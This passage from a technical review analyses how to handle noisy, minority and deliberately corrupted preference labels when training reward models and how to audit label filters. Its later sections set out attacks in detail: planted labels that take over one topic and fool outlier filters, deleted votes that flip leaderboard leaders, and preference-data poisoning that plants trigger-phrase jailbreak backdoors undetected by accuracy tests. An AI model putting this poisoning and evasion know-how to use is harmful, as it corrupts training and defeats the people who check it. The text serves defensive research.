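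*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that five responses are enough to identify the mix, except in a set of special cases with zero probability. Fang and colleagues call this generic identifiability, unlike strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions. The proof covers two groups and assumes that the exact preference share on every pair is known, so a team can't use it to work out how many labels to buy. Without the assumption of two Bradley–Terry groups, pairwise labels can't identify the mix.

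Richer answers reduce the number of responses needed. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that four are enough for two groups if annotators rank their top three. (The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings.)

Even a perfect estimate of the mixture doesn't identify which individual labels are errors. In the 10,000-label example, a label for plain text has a 62.5% probability (500/800) of coming from the minority. Knowing who gave each label can improve this estimate. Suppose 5% of annotators always choose plain text and the others do so by mistake 3.2% of the time. If the same person chooses plain text twice, the probability that they belong to the minority rises to 98%, assuming that mistakes are independent. But a saboteur who always chose plain text would be indistinguishable from the minority.

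In *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015) count how often each item won minus how often it lost for each annotator, cluster annotators with similar counts, and fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each cluster. Everyone must compare items from the same pool, though. With 1,000 people in two equal groups and 1,000 items, the theoretical guarantee requires about 337,000 comparisons per person and still allows 14% of each group to be put in the wrong cluster. The method may well work with far fewer comparisons than the theorem requires.

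### Group reward models and MaxMin-RLHF

Reward models can group annotators who have never judged the same responses. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do this as follows:

1. Start with one reward model for each group, having decided how many groups there are.
2. Assign each annotator to the model that gives their labels, taken together, the highest probability.
3. Retrain each model on the labels of the annotators assigned to it.
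4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
5. Train the assistant. At each step, find the group whose reward model gives the assistant's responses the lowest reward, and update the assistant to raise that reward.

To show why this might be necessary, the team trained ordinary reward models on simulated annotators with opposing tastes, played by GPT-4:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
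|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even without a filter, a single reward model predicted the minority's preferences less accurately than chance when the majority outnumbered the minority 2:1, so a filter would add to an existing loss of accuracy.

In the simulation, the grouping put all users in the correct cluster after four rounds. On one dataset, the assistant then trained with MaxMin-RLHF beat the starting model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. An ordinary assistant scored 56.0% and 52.0% when trained, like the MaxMin-RLHF assistant, on equal amounts of data from each group, and 55.1% and 45.1% when trained on data split 10:1. With only 50 test prompts, MaxMin-RLHF's advantage over the ordinary assistant trained on equal data could be chance.

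In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the team's film-review experiment with smaller minorities. They found that MaxMin-RLHF came close to treating the groups equally only when the minority reached about 20%. With fewer labels, the minority's reward model is too inaccurate to protect that group. Their alternative trains one shared layer on everybody's labels and adds a small output for each group, which helps when the groups share some tastes.

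In a new film-review test where both groups liked short reviews, the minority's average score was 0.69 when its share was 1%, up from 0.59 with MaxMin-RLHF. On school mathematics problems, the better method depended on the minority's size. Both methods were compared with a reference assistant trained on the true rewards and judged by the minority's standards. When the minority's share was 5%, the shared version beat the reference in 25% of comparisons and MaxMin-RLHF in 5%. When the share was 20%, MaxMin-RLHF won 32% and the shared version 23%.

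Halpern and colleagues' method doesn't need annotator identities. They train several reward models so that, on each pair, the weighted share of models that score A higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. They also prove that dropping extreme models weakens this match only slightly. Dropping a whole model for its overall disagreement is gentler on rare preferences than dropping labels one at a time. A model that reflects screen-reader users' preferences might differ from the majority on tables but match it on nearly everything else, so it wouldn't count as extreme.

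| Approach | What it needs that a filter does not |
|---|---|
| Mixture of two Bradley–Terry models | At least five responses per prompt and accurate shares for every pair, or rankings from each person |
| Clustering by wins and losses | Annotator identities, and many comparisons per person from one pool of items |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Annotator identities, several labels per person, the number of groups, and a minority that isn't too small |
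| SharedRep-RLHF | Each annotator's group, and tastes that the groups share |
| Calibrated set of reward models | Several labels per pair |

None of these methods decides which groups deserve a voice. If saboteurs formed a cluster of their own, MaxMin-RLHF would protect their interests too.

### The case for a single policy

A developer who releases one assistant might reasonably object that it has to pick some format when a user asks it to compare two phones. If 95% of people want a table and nothing in the prompt identifies the other 5%, a table is the best guess. On this view, minority labels mostly add noise to a decision the majority would win anyway, and keeping several reward models uses more resources without changing the answer.

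That is a fair argument about which response to give, but a weak one for deleting the labels. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that the best single policy maximises the average reward across types of user. If a table is slightly convenient for most people and unusable for a few, plain text could have the higher average reward. A developer who has deleted the labels from those few people can't tell whether it does.

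A single policy can also give different answers to different prompts. When a user mentions a screen reader, the assistant should switch to plain text, and it would have learned to do so from the labels the filter deleted. If the prompt doesn't indicate which answer the user would prefer, Halpern and colleagues suggest showing several answers, combining them, or choosing among policies at random in proportion to their support.

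Even without a filter, combining everyone's preferences into one set of scores doesn't give a minority its proportional share. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed a proposal to average people's preference weights for dilemmas facing driverless cars. Suppose two groups agree on half of all choices and the minority is 20% of the population. By their formula, the minority gets its way in 15.6% of the disputed cases. If the groups agree on only a sixth of choices, that falls to 6%. In the first case, removing half of the minority's reports would cut its share to 7.9%. Reward-model training also gives everyone one set of scores, though it isn't exactly this kind of averaging.

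The objection is strongest when the groups want incompatible things, the groups cannot be distinguished by any prompt, and the stakes are equal. Even then, the developer can train on all the labels and let the majority prevail, while still knowing how many people disagreed.

### Auditing what the filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues warn that filtering before training may discard valid signal, and consider it most appropriate when the problems can be traced to particular annotators or items. A team can calculate the share of labels removed for each annotator group and topic to see where its own filter removes the most.

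Suppose screen-reader users supplied 1,000 of the 10,000 labels in the example, including the 500 valid labels for plain text, and that both groups slip on 3% of their labels:

| Annotators | Labels | Errors | Labels removed | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-reader users | 1,000 | 30 | 331 | 33% |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 270 | 169 | 1.9% |

The filter removes screen-reader users' labels about 18 times as often as the other group's, although both groups are equally careful. At the other group's rate, screen-reader users would have lost 19 labels. The filter removed 312 more than that, and this excess is the number of valid minority labels it removed.

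In real data, nobody knows how many labels are wrong. If the filter removes more of one group's labels, the group may hold a different view, but it may also have received badly translated instructions or worked on harder prompts. If the group does as well as everyone else on pairs with an obvious answer but loses far more labels elsewhere, carelessness is an unlikely cause. A careful person from the group should then read a sample of the removed labels before anyone permanently deletes them.

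Removal rates for different groups should be compared within topics. If one group mostly judges poetry, and the filter removes many poetry labels from everyone, that group's overall removal rate will be high for that reason alone. The calculation should exclude labels that the filter could never have flagged.

Removal rates for small groups are uncertain. If the filter removes five of a group's 100 labels, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, and the range is wider if a few people supplied most of the labels. An audit of 40 groups across ten topics compares 400 rates, and about 20 of them would look unusual at the 5% level by chance.

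Equal removal rates across annotator groups don't prove that the filter is harmless, because it may remove one group's mistakes and another's considered opinions at the same rate. The relevant group may also be missing from the records, since few projects ask annotators whether they use a screen reader. The team should therefore also compare removal rates by features of the chosen response, such as its layout, length or language. If the filter removes labels favouring plain text over tables far more often than the reverse, the team has reason to find out who chose plain text and why, even if the dataset contains no information about its annotators.

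## Deliberately corrupted labels

An attacker can choose which labels to corrupt, whereas careless annotators make mistakes on whatever prompts they receive. Sparse-outlier methods assume that bad labels are rare and disagree strongly with the fitted scores. Whether an attack breaks these assumptions depends more on which labels the attacker controls than on how many.

### Three patterns of corruption

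Random flipping reverses every label with the same small probability, so bad labels are rare everywhere. Only the flips on clear-cut pairs produce large misfits, which a filter would find most easily, but flips on close pairs can do more harm. *Aligning to Illusions* reversed 30% of the labels in Anthropic's HH data in two ways. Reversing the labels on the pairs with the largest margins changed the preference of the smaller of its two reward models on 23% of pairs. Reversing those on the pairs with the smallest margins changed that model's preference on 40%, almost as many as after random swaps of half the dataset (44%).

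If a hostile group of annotators votes against the better response on every subject and supplies 10% of the labels on each pair, anonymous data look exactly as they would if honest annotators picked the worse response by mistake 10% of the time. The two cases can be distinguished if annotators are identified. With honest mistakes, everyone contradicts clear majorities about 10% of the time, whereas with a hostile group, most people almost never do and a few almost always do.

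Planted labels on one topic can be very rare in the dataset and still outnumber the honest labels on that topic. The honest labels then have the large misfits.

### An attack on one topic

Suppose 200 labels in a dataset of 100,000 concern the safety of one company's product. An attacker supplies 150 of them, all favouring responses that call the product safe. The other 50 come from honest annotators, who all favour responses that mention its risks. The corruption rate is 0.15% overall but 75% among the labels about the product's safety.

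What a filter does with these labels depends on how closely the reward model has fitted the topic. Suppose the team trains the model in the ordinary way, then flags labels by R³M's rule at a penalty of 0.7, which means any label with a probability below 30%:

| Stage of training | Margin for the honest answer | Probability of a planted label | Probability of an honest label | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
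| The model applies what it learned from other topics | 2 | 12% | 88% | the 150 planted labels |
| It has partly adapted to this topic | 0 | 50% | 50% | none |
| It fits this topic fully | −1.10 | 75% | 25% | the 50 honest labels |

The filter helps only while the model has not learned patterns specific to the topic. A more flexible model or longer training makes the filter's results worse. Deleting the 50 flagged labels removes every label on the topic that disagrees with the attacker's answer, so the next reward model is trained without any evidence against it.

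Huber-LASSO has the same problem. If all 200 labels were on one pair, the honest ones would have a residual of 1.5 and the planted ones 0.5, so a penalty of 1 would flag all 50 honest labels and none of the planted ones. The robot experiments with R³M don't test this case, because Bukharin and colleagues spread the corrupted labels across every batch.

### How much corruption a ranking can survive

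Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions*, consider an adversary who knows the true scores and can add, delete or change comparisons. Each link in the comparison graph is either clean or fully controlled by the adversary. They prove that unlimited votes on the clean links determine the true scores if and only if every split of the responses into two groups has more clean links than corrupted ones between the groups.

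Suppose there are two groups of ten responses. Annotators compare every pair within each group but only three pairs across the groups. If an adversary controls the labels on two of those three pairs, nobody can reliably work out how the groups compare, even though 91 of the 93 pairs have clean labels.

When annotators compare enough randomly chosen pairs, the limit on corrupted links is a quarter of the links at each response. The limit is a quarter rather than half because the adversary can target the links between two groups of responses. If the groups are equal in size, only about half of each response's links cross between them, so corrupting a quarter of all its links can corrupt about half of those that cross.

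Agarwal and colleagues use loops to find corrupted links, as Huber-LASSO does. If annotators prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they prefer A to C by 4 to 1. A loop that clearly breaks this rule must contain a corrupted link. Their algorithm looks for a small set of links that accounts for all such loops, deletes them and ranks the responses using the rest. In simulations with 50 items, the algorithm's error stayed flat until corruption became heavy, while the error of two standard methods rose steadily.

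The proof covers much less corruption than the simulations. It allows a corrupted share of at most log(d)/(125 log n) at each item, where n is the number of items and d is the expected number of links per item. This never exceeds 1/125, so the guarantee doesn't cover even one corrupted link unless annotators compare each response with at least 125 others. Nguyen and colleagues' guarantee for CURATRON, which is also for sparse adversarial corruption, has the same weakness.

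Agarwal and colleagues examined the comparison graphs of two existing datasets, one comparing GIFs and the other YouTube videos, and found that one corrupted link was enough to break their condition in each. In a preference dataset with one label per pair, corrupting any label is enough to break the condition, because that label is the only link between the two responses.

### Hostile annotators

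Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016), in *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, assume that a share η of the labels comes from honest annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model. The rest come from adversaries who reverse its probabilities. These labels change the recorded shares exactly as slips do, so if η is known, a simple correction runs the earlier arithmetic for slips backwards. With 10% hostile labels, a recorded share of 66% means an honest share of 70%. The method doesn't need to decide which labels are hostile, but it does need more of them to find the top-ranked items:

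| Hostile share of labels | Labels needed if the share is known | Growth in the upper bound if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times as many | 1.5 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 16 times |
| 40% | 25 times | 625 times |

At 50% corruption, the labels are no better than coin tosses, so no number of them is enough. Suh and colleagues don't know whether the larger number of labels in the last column is unavoidable. They also consider annotators who answer at random, which does less damage. Even if half the labels are random, a team that knows this needs only about four times as many labels as it would if none were.

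If the team uses the dataset's overall rate of 0.15%, the correction does not help with the topic in the earlier example. It changes the honest answer's recorded share from 25% to 24.9%.

Real attackers needn't reverse every vote. Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022), in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, allow hostile voters to know the true scores, the honest votes and the ranking algorithm, and to coordinate their answers. They show that a standard method called Rank Centrality can then give badly wrong scores even when the hostile voters are a small fixed share of the total. Their alternative removes voters instead of individual votes:

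1. For each item, have the same set of voters compare it with all its rivals.
2. For every possible pattern of favouring some rivals over others, measure how far each voter is from the median voter.
3. If more voters stand out on one pattern than chance would explain, remove them.
4. Rank the items using the remaining votes.

The method keeps hostile voters whose answers are close to those of honest voters, because these hostile voters do little damage. It works when most voters are honest. Datar and colleagues prove that no algorithm can work for all possible scores when at least half the voters are hostile.

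Most preference datasets have too few votes per pair to use this result. With 10% hostile voters and 35 rivals for each item, the theorem requires nearly 1,000 votes per pair. Most of the people who judged each item must also be honest. In the one-topic attack, 99.85% of all labels are honest, but the attacker still has the majority on the items under attack.

### Trimmed likelihood

Mandal and colleagues bring this kind of guarantee to reward models whose scores are weighted sums of features. Their adversary can inspect the dataset and alter a share ε of its N entries in any way, including the features of the responses as well as the labels. To fit the reward weights θ, they choose θ and a set S of (1 − ε)N labels to maximise

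Σ log σ(m), summed over the labels in S,

where m is each label's margin under θ. This is a trimmed likelihood, because the worst-fitting share ε of the labels doesn't count. The algorithm works like iterative least trimmed squares, alternating between choosing the best-fitting labels and refitting the weights to them, but with log loss in place of squared error.

The better the data cover the features, the faster the guaranteed error shrinks as ε falls. If every combination of features varies enough between the compared responses, the bounds on the error in the weights and on the resulting loss in the policy's performance grow almost in proportion to ε. Under weaker coverage conditions, the bound on the policy's loss grows with √ε or ε^(1/4). If ε falls to a sixteenth, these three bounds on the policy's loss fall to roughly a sixteenth, a quarter and a half, respectively.

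A rare topic can easily fail the strongest coverage condition, which requires the variation in every direction, ξ, to be at least 5ε. Suppose the features are scaled so that no response's feature vector is longer than 1, and a feature specific to the 200-label topic differs by 1 between the two responses in each pair. The average squared difference in that feature over the whole dataset is 200/100,000, or 0.002, but the condition requires 0.0075. For the condition to hold with this scaling, planted labels could make up at most a fifth of the topic.

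The trimmed likelihood would also favour removing the wrong labels. If the model can fit the topic separately, the 200 labels have a total log loss of about 112. Deleting either the 50 honest labels or the 150 planted ones would remove all of this loss, but the reduction per deletion is 2.2 for the honest labels and only 0.75 for the planted ones.

With ε set correctly at 0.15%, the algorithm might not remove any labels on the topic. If 10,000 of the other labels are on pairs with a margin of 3, honest variation will produce about 470 labels that contradict that margin. Each of these has a log loss of 3.05, more than any label on the topic, so they would fill the quota of 150.

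Mandal and colleagues tried their method only in a simulated grid world, and describe fine-tuning language models as a challenge for future work.

### How few votes can change a ranking

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader of a ranking. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes, and refitted the Bradley–Terry model to confirm the change.

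| Ranking | Votes | Deletions sufficient to change the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) |

Both Chatbot Arena votes favored a much weaker model over one of the two leading versions of GPT-4. When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it judged that a typical user would have preferred GPT-4's answer both times. They suggest that such votes could be seen as "outlier" preferences. A sparse-outlier filter would probably flag them early, since a vote for a much weaker model has a large residual. Cleaning the data could therefore change the leader, and the team might never learn whether the votes it removed were mistakes or fair judgments of poor answers.

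MT-bench may be more stable because it uses expert annotators and questions designed to separate the models. The leader is also easier to change when the top models are close. When Huang and colleagues left out every Chatbot Arena comparison involving the second-placed model, they had to delete 38 comparisons instead of two to change the leader.

These experiments remove votes already cast, whereas an attacker would add votes. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Min and colleagues in which a few hundred manipulated votes out of 1.7 million, roughly 0.02%, significantly changed the top of the Chatbot Arena ranking.

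### Poisoned preference data in language models

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a malicious annotator who corrupts part of Anthropic's harmlessness data to plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. On prompts containing the phrase, poisoning 0.5% of the data (212 examples) reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer response from 75% to 44%, and poisoning 4% reduced it to about 30%. On ordinary prompts the reward model remained accurate even with 10% of the data poisoned, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

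Getting the backdoor into the finished assistant was harder. In models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to corrupt about 5% of the labels. Smaller shares were enough when training ran longer or the attacker concentrated on one harmful topic.

A backdoor is even harder for a residual-based filter to find than the 150 planted labels, which 50 honest labels on the same topic contradicted. If only the attacker's prompts contain the secret phrase, no honest label contradicts the planted ones. Once the reward model has learned the phrase's effect, it gives all the planted labels a high probability. Training on four-fifths of the data and scoring the remaining fifth doesn't help much, because the phrase appears in every fifth.

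Later studies also found effects from small shares of poisoned data. *SAFER* (2025) cites work by Pathmanathan and colleagues, in which poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO, and by Wu and colleagues, who manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of preference labels. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes results from the PoisonBench benchmark, in which small amounts of poisoned preference data changed the behaviour of a wide range of models. Some backdoors also responded to variants of the secret phrase that were not in the training data.

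*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that an attacker who can only add new comparisons may need a large number of them to mislead training. This finding is compatible with the more alarming results if the attackers have different aims. An attacker who wants to change a model's behaviour in general has to outweigh honest labels on many subjects, while one who plants a backdoor may have no honest labels to outweigh.

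### A defence that doesn't look for bad labels

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes Trim-K, which deletes the K pairs whose flips would change training the most, without trying to identify which labels are corrupted. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. In a DPO model whose scores are weighted sums of features, flipping a label changes its effect on training by an amount that depends only on how different the two responses' features are, so this amount can be calculated in advance for every pair.

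They tested both versions on 160,000 training pairs from the SHP dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped. The table shows how far each trained model's choices were from those of a model trained on clean data, measured by KL divergence (zero means no difference):

| Attack | Without trimming | Trim-K | Softer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips on the highest-impact pairs | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
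| Flips chosen to steer the model towards a target | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

In the second row, all three methods include an extra penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The large gain in the first row is close to a best case, because the attack targets the kind of pairs the defence removes. Against the targeted attack, trimming reduced the difference by only 9%. At smaller attack sizes, the defence sometimes did more harm than the attack, because it deletes or downweights good data and limits how much the model can learn.

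Trim-K has a worst-case guarantee as long as K is at least the true number of flips. But the bound a team can calculate is never better than the bound for leaving the data alone. Without any defence, K flips can change the average training gradient by at most (s₁ + … + s_K)/N, where s₁, s₂ and so on are the possible effects of a flip, from largest to smallest. The calculable bound for Trim-K contains this same sum and adds two nonnegative terms. Yang and colleagues also give a tighter bound, but it depends on the clean labels, which the defender doesn't have.

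In the one-topic attack, Trim-K would delete 150 of the 100,000 pairs. It would remove the planted labels only if the responses on that topic happened to be among the most different in the dataset.

### What to add to a filter

The filter's main weakness is that it treats whatever most labels support as the truth. Information from outside the labels can correct this.

Limiting how many labels each annotator can give makes it harder for an attacker to gain a local majority. Suppose the 50 honest labels on the topic came from 25 people, and the attacker used one account. A limit of five labels per person per topic would cut the planted labels from 150 to five, or 9% of those remaining. If the attacker had 30 accounts, the same limit might remove nothing, so the team also needs to verify who its annotators are. For leaderboards, Huang and colleagues mention authentication, rate limits and malicious-vote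 detection as defences others have proposed.

Random assignment of prompts may help even more. An attacker who labels 150 randomly chosen prompts would contribute only 0.3 labels to the 200-label topic on average. To expect a majority of that topic's labels, they would need to supply more than half of the dataset. In Anthropic's HH data, the same person wrote each prompt and judged the responses, which gives an attacker control over both. Rando and Tramèr point out that one annotator could write the prompt and another rank the responses.

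Trusted labels come from people the team knows, who judge a sample of pairs without seeing the recorded choice. Suppose two careful people agree on 80% of the pairs in a topic, and trusted annotators judge 20 pairs from that topic again. They should disagree with about four of the recorded labels if all the labels are honest, and with about 14 if 75% were planted in favour of the worse response.

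The sample has to come from the topic itself, because a random 1,000 labels from the whole dataset would include only one or two of the planted ones among many more honest disagreements. Overall accuracy cannot replace this sample. When *Aligning to Illusions* swapped 10% of all labels at random, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Statistical tests detected the corruption, but they needed several trained models or a known-clean reference.

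Asking the original annotators to confirm their choices is a poor way to detect tampering. In another experiment from *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people chose between two AI responses and then had to justify their choice. On some trials, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps.

The team can use topic-level checks to decide where to use its trusted labels. If every topic had 200 labels, the dataset would have 500 topics, and checking 20 labels in each would take 10,000 judgements. A team that can't collect that many can start with topics where wrong answers would do the most harm, where a few accounts supplied most of the labels, or where the filter removed an unusually large share. In the one-topic attack, the filter removes 25% of the topic's labels. Whoever reviews the removed labels should also read the remaining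 ones, since those may be the planted labels.

Sorting prompts by subject may miss a backdoor, because its secret phrase can appear in prompts about anything. The team can also group prompts by recurring unusual phrases and have trusted annotators judge a sample from each group.

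## Choosing what to do with flagged labels and testing the result

A team can remove a flagged label, flip it to favour the other response, give it less weight in training, or ask people to judge the pair again. The right choice depends on why the filter flagged the label, which the team can't tell from the flag alone.

### What a false flag costs

Removal makes sense if a label carries no useful information, as with a careless click. Flipping makes sense only if the annotator meant to choose the other response. Down-weighting is a compromise for labels that are probably but not certainly wrong. Relabelling depends on careful people being able to tell a mistake from a reasonable choice when they see the pair again.

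Suppose 100 labels split 73 to 27 in favour of A, and the filter flags ten of the 27. If the annotators intended those ten choices, the correct margin is 0.99. If all ten are slips by people who meant to choose A, the correct split is 83 to 17 and the correct margin is 1.59.

| Treatment of the ten labels | Fitted margin if they are honest (correct: 0.99) | Fitted margin if they are slips (correct: 1.59) |
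|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Halve their weight | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Remove | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Flip | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| Relabel, replacing the old labels | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| Relabel, keeping the old labels as well | 0.99 | 1.04 |

Flipping the flagged labels gives exactly the right answer if every flag is correct, but the worst answer if every flag is false. Halving their weight distorts the margin less than removing or flipping them when they reflect annotators' real judgments, but it corrects only about a third of the error that slips cause.

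The relabelling rows assume one careful new judgement per flagged label. Replacing honest labels still inflates the margin, because only labels that chose B are judged again, and 73% of the new judgements favour A. Keeping the old labels avoids this bias but leaves the slips in. It is better to ask the new annotators whether a careful person could reasonably have preferred each response, and to remove the old label only if they agree that the choice was unreasonable.

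Relabelling is also expensive, because collecting three judgements for each of 5,000 flagged labels takes 15,000 judgements. Some teams use AI models instead of people. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes a set of 256 trusted pairs from the Reddit summary data, in which the team flipped a label only if three different language models all judged it wrong. Requiring all three to agree prevents some false corrections, but not those that come from a bias the models share.

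A single label is rarely enough evidence for a flip. Luo and colleagues prove that if reversed labels were as common as correct ones, even the best possible rule for spotting them would be wrong 27% of the time at a true margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. The margins would have to be around 11.5 or more to identify every reversed label among 100,000.

Luo and colleagues' method puts three of the treatments on one scale. A label with a weight of 1 counts in full, one with a weight of ½ has no effect, and one with a weight of 0 counts as a vote for the other response. In simulations, tuning on clean data mostly led to down-weighting, because reversing even a few good labels hurt more than reversing a bad one helped. For their language model, they chose settings that kept every weight at or above 0.54, so the method never reversed a label.

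### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

Yeh and Li tested 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They cleaned four datasets with each method, trained Llama3-8B on the results with DPO, and compared it with the same model trained on the uncleaned data. The methods rely on five kinds of evidence:

- GPT-4o scores both responses, and the method flags the label if the rejected response scores higher.
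- The reward gap is a label's margin, averaged over eight models trained on the same dataset. The method flags a fixed share of labels with the lowest gaps.
- A committee of six publicly available reward models votes on each pair. One version flags the label if all six prefer the rejected response, and the other if more than half do.
- Topic tags describe each prompt. The method keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most tags or the most varied ones, without considering the labels.
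- Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) measures how much a prompt helps a language model predict a response. One version uses the chosen response's score, and the other uses the gap between the two responses' scores.

Yeh and Li measured the average reward that a separate reward model gave to each trained model's responses. They also measured the win-tie rate, which is the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o rated the new model's response at least as highly as the uncleaned model's. The table shows average rewards, with win-tie rates in brackets:

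| Method | Anthropic HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 (49%) | 4.19 (67.5%) | 6.93 (73%) | 5.66 (47%) |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 (57%) | 3.99 (58.5%) | 5.75 (62.5%) | 5.30 (51.5%) |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 (68%) | 3.89 (68%) | 6.48 (66.5%) | 6.53 (63.5%) |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 (52%) | 4.11 (69%) | 6.13 (64.5%) | 5.21 (46.5%) |
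| Whole committee, remove | 6.28 (61.5%) | 4.05 (63%) | 3.27 (52.5%) | 5.21 (52%) |
| Whole committee, flip | 6.84 (62.5%) | 4.02 (63%) | 3.20 (55.5%) | 5.37 (42%) |
| Committee majority, remove | 7.29 (70.5%) | 4.25 (65%) | 8.48 (77%) | 6.83 (75%) |
| Committee majority, flip | 7.01 (69.5%) | 4.03 (63.5%) | 3.18 (55%) | 5.46 (49.5%) |
| Most topic tags | 6.72 (76%) | 4.00 (63.5%) | 7.03 (78%) | 6.52 (55%) |
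| Most varied tags | 6.77 (69.5%) | 3.91 (63.5%) | 7.17 (71%) | 6.68 (62.5%) |
| IFD, remove | 3.97 (38.5%) | 3.84 (58%) | 6.24 (67.5%) | 5.83 (53%) |
| IFD gap, remove | 5.82 (73%) | 3.99 (69%) | 7.11 (77%) | 6.75 (65%) |
| IFD gap, flip | 5.33 (56.5%) | 4.07 (65%) | 5.23 (66%) | 5.50 (47.5%) |

Removing flagged labels gave a higher average reward than flipping them in 16 of 20 comparisons, which covered five flagging methods on each of the four datasets. Removal also beat no cleaning in 13 of the 20 cases, while flipping did so in only three.

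Yeh and Li examined 50 labels flagged in HelpSteer2 and found that many of the prompts were vague, or asked for product descriptions without giving any product data. Both responses to such a prompt tend to be poor, which may be why flipping the label doesn't help.

Removing labels rejected by most of the committee gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. It also raised the average reward in 26 of 28 tests with other training algorithms and 11 of 16 with other base models. This method has an advantage over a sparse-outlier filter because its evidence comes from models trained on other data.

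Higher scores after cleaning don't prove that the removed labels were wrong. On HH, keeping only the 6,000 prompts with the most tags discarded about 96% of the data without considering the labels, yet it raised the average reward more than the reward-gap filter did. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the labels that all six reward models rejected lowered the reward from 6.32 to 3.27. Also removing the labels that a smaller majority rejected raised it to 8.48, a reversal that label errors alone can't easily explain.

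Win-tie rates count ties in the new model's favour, so a rate above 50% doesn't by itself show that the new model is better. If GPT-4o rated the responses equally on 30% of prompts, two equally good models would score 65%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods had win-tie rates above 50%, but ten of them lowered the average reward.

The benchmark's 13 methods did not include Huber-LASSO or R³M. Yeh and Li acknowledge that the benchmark can't measure how many bad labels a method finds or how many good ones it wrongly flags, because they don't know which labels are correct.

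### The reward-gap filter

The reward-gap filter is the method in the benchmark most similar to sparse-outlier flagging. Like R³M and its two-pass baseline, it uses margins to assess labels, but it averages the margins of several models and flags a fixed share of labels instead of using a threshold.

The idea comes from Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on the HH data, each with the labels in a different random order. About 25% of the training labels had a negative average margin, even though every model had trained on them.

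The team then sorted a validation set by average margin and had GPT-4 label the same pairs. GPT-4's labels matched the annotators' for 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins, 54% of pairs with margins near zero, and 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins.

In another test, Wang and colleagues divided the labels into tenths by margin and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two tenths with the lowest margins did worse than chance, and flipping those labels improved the results. This would happen even if no annotator had made a mistake. The labels with the lowest margins mostly favour the weaker response, so a model trained on them alone learns to prefer weaker responses.

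Yeh and Li tested the filter at four removal levels, with mixed results for average reward:

| Dataset | No cleaning | 10% removed | 20% removed | 30% removed | 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 6.00 | 6.14 | 5.93 | 6.33 | 6.06 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.99 | 3.89 | 3.84 | 3.73 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.00 | 6.48 | 5.88 | 5.87 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.66 | 6.53 | 6.40 | 6.54 |

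The filter did better than no cleaning in only six of the 16 cases. On UltraFeedback, the reward fell further with every increase in the share removed. The HH results went up and down as the share rose, so differences of two or three tenths may be due to chance.

The measured benefit also depends on the evaluator. In the main results, which use a removal share picked for good performance, the filter improved the average reward on every dataset except UltraFeedback. When Yeh and Li scored the same models with two other reward models, both scores improved only on HH.

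### Leaving some labels unmatched

Two methods from 2026 handle bad labels without outlier variables. Both learn from single responses recorded as good or bad, so neither applies directly to comparisons between two responses.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* calls its method SelectiveRM. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to match one set of points to another. Here it matches recorded labels to the reward model's predictions, as follows:

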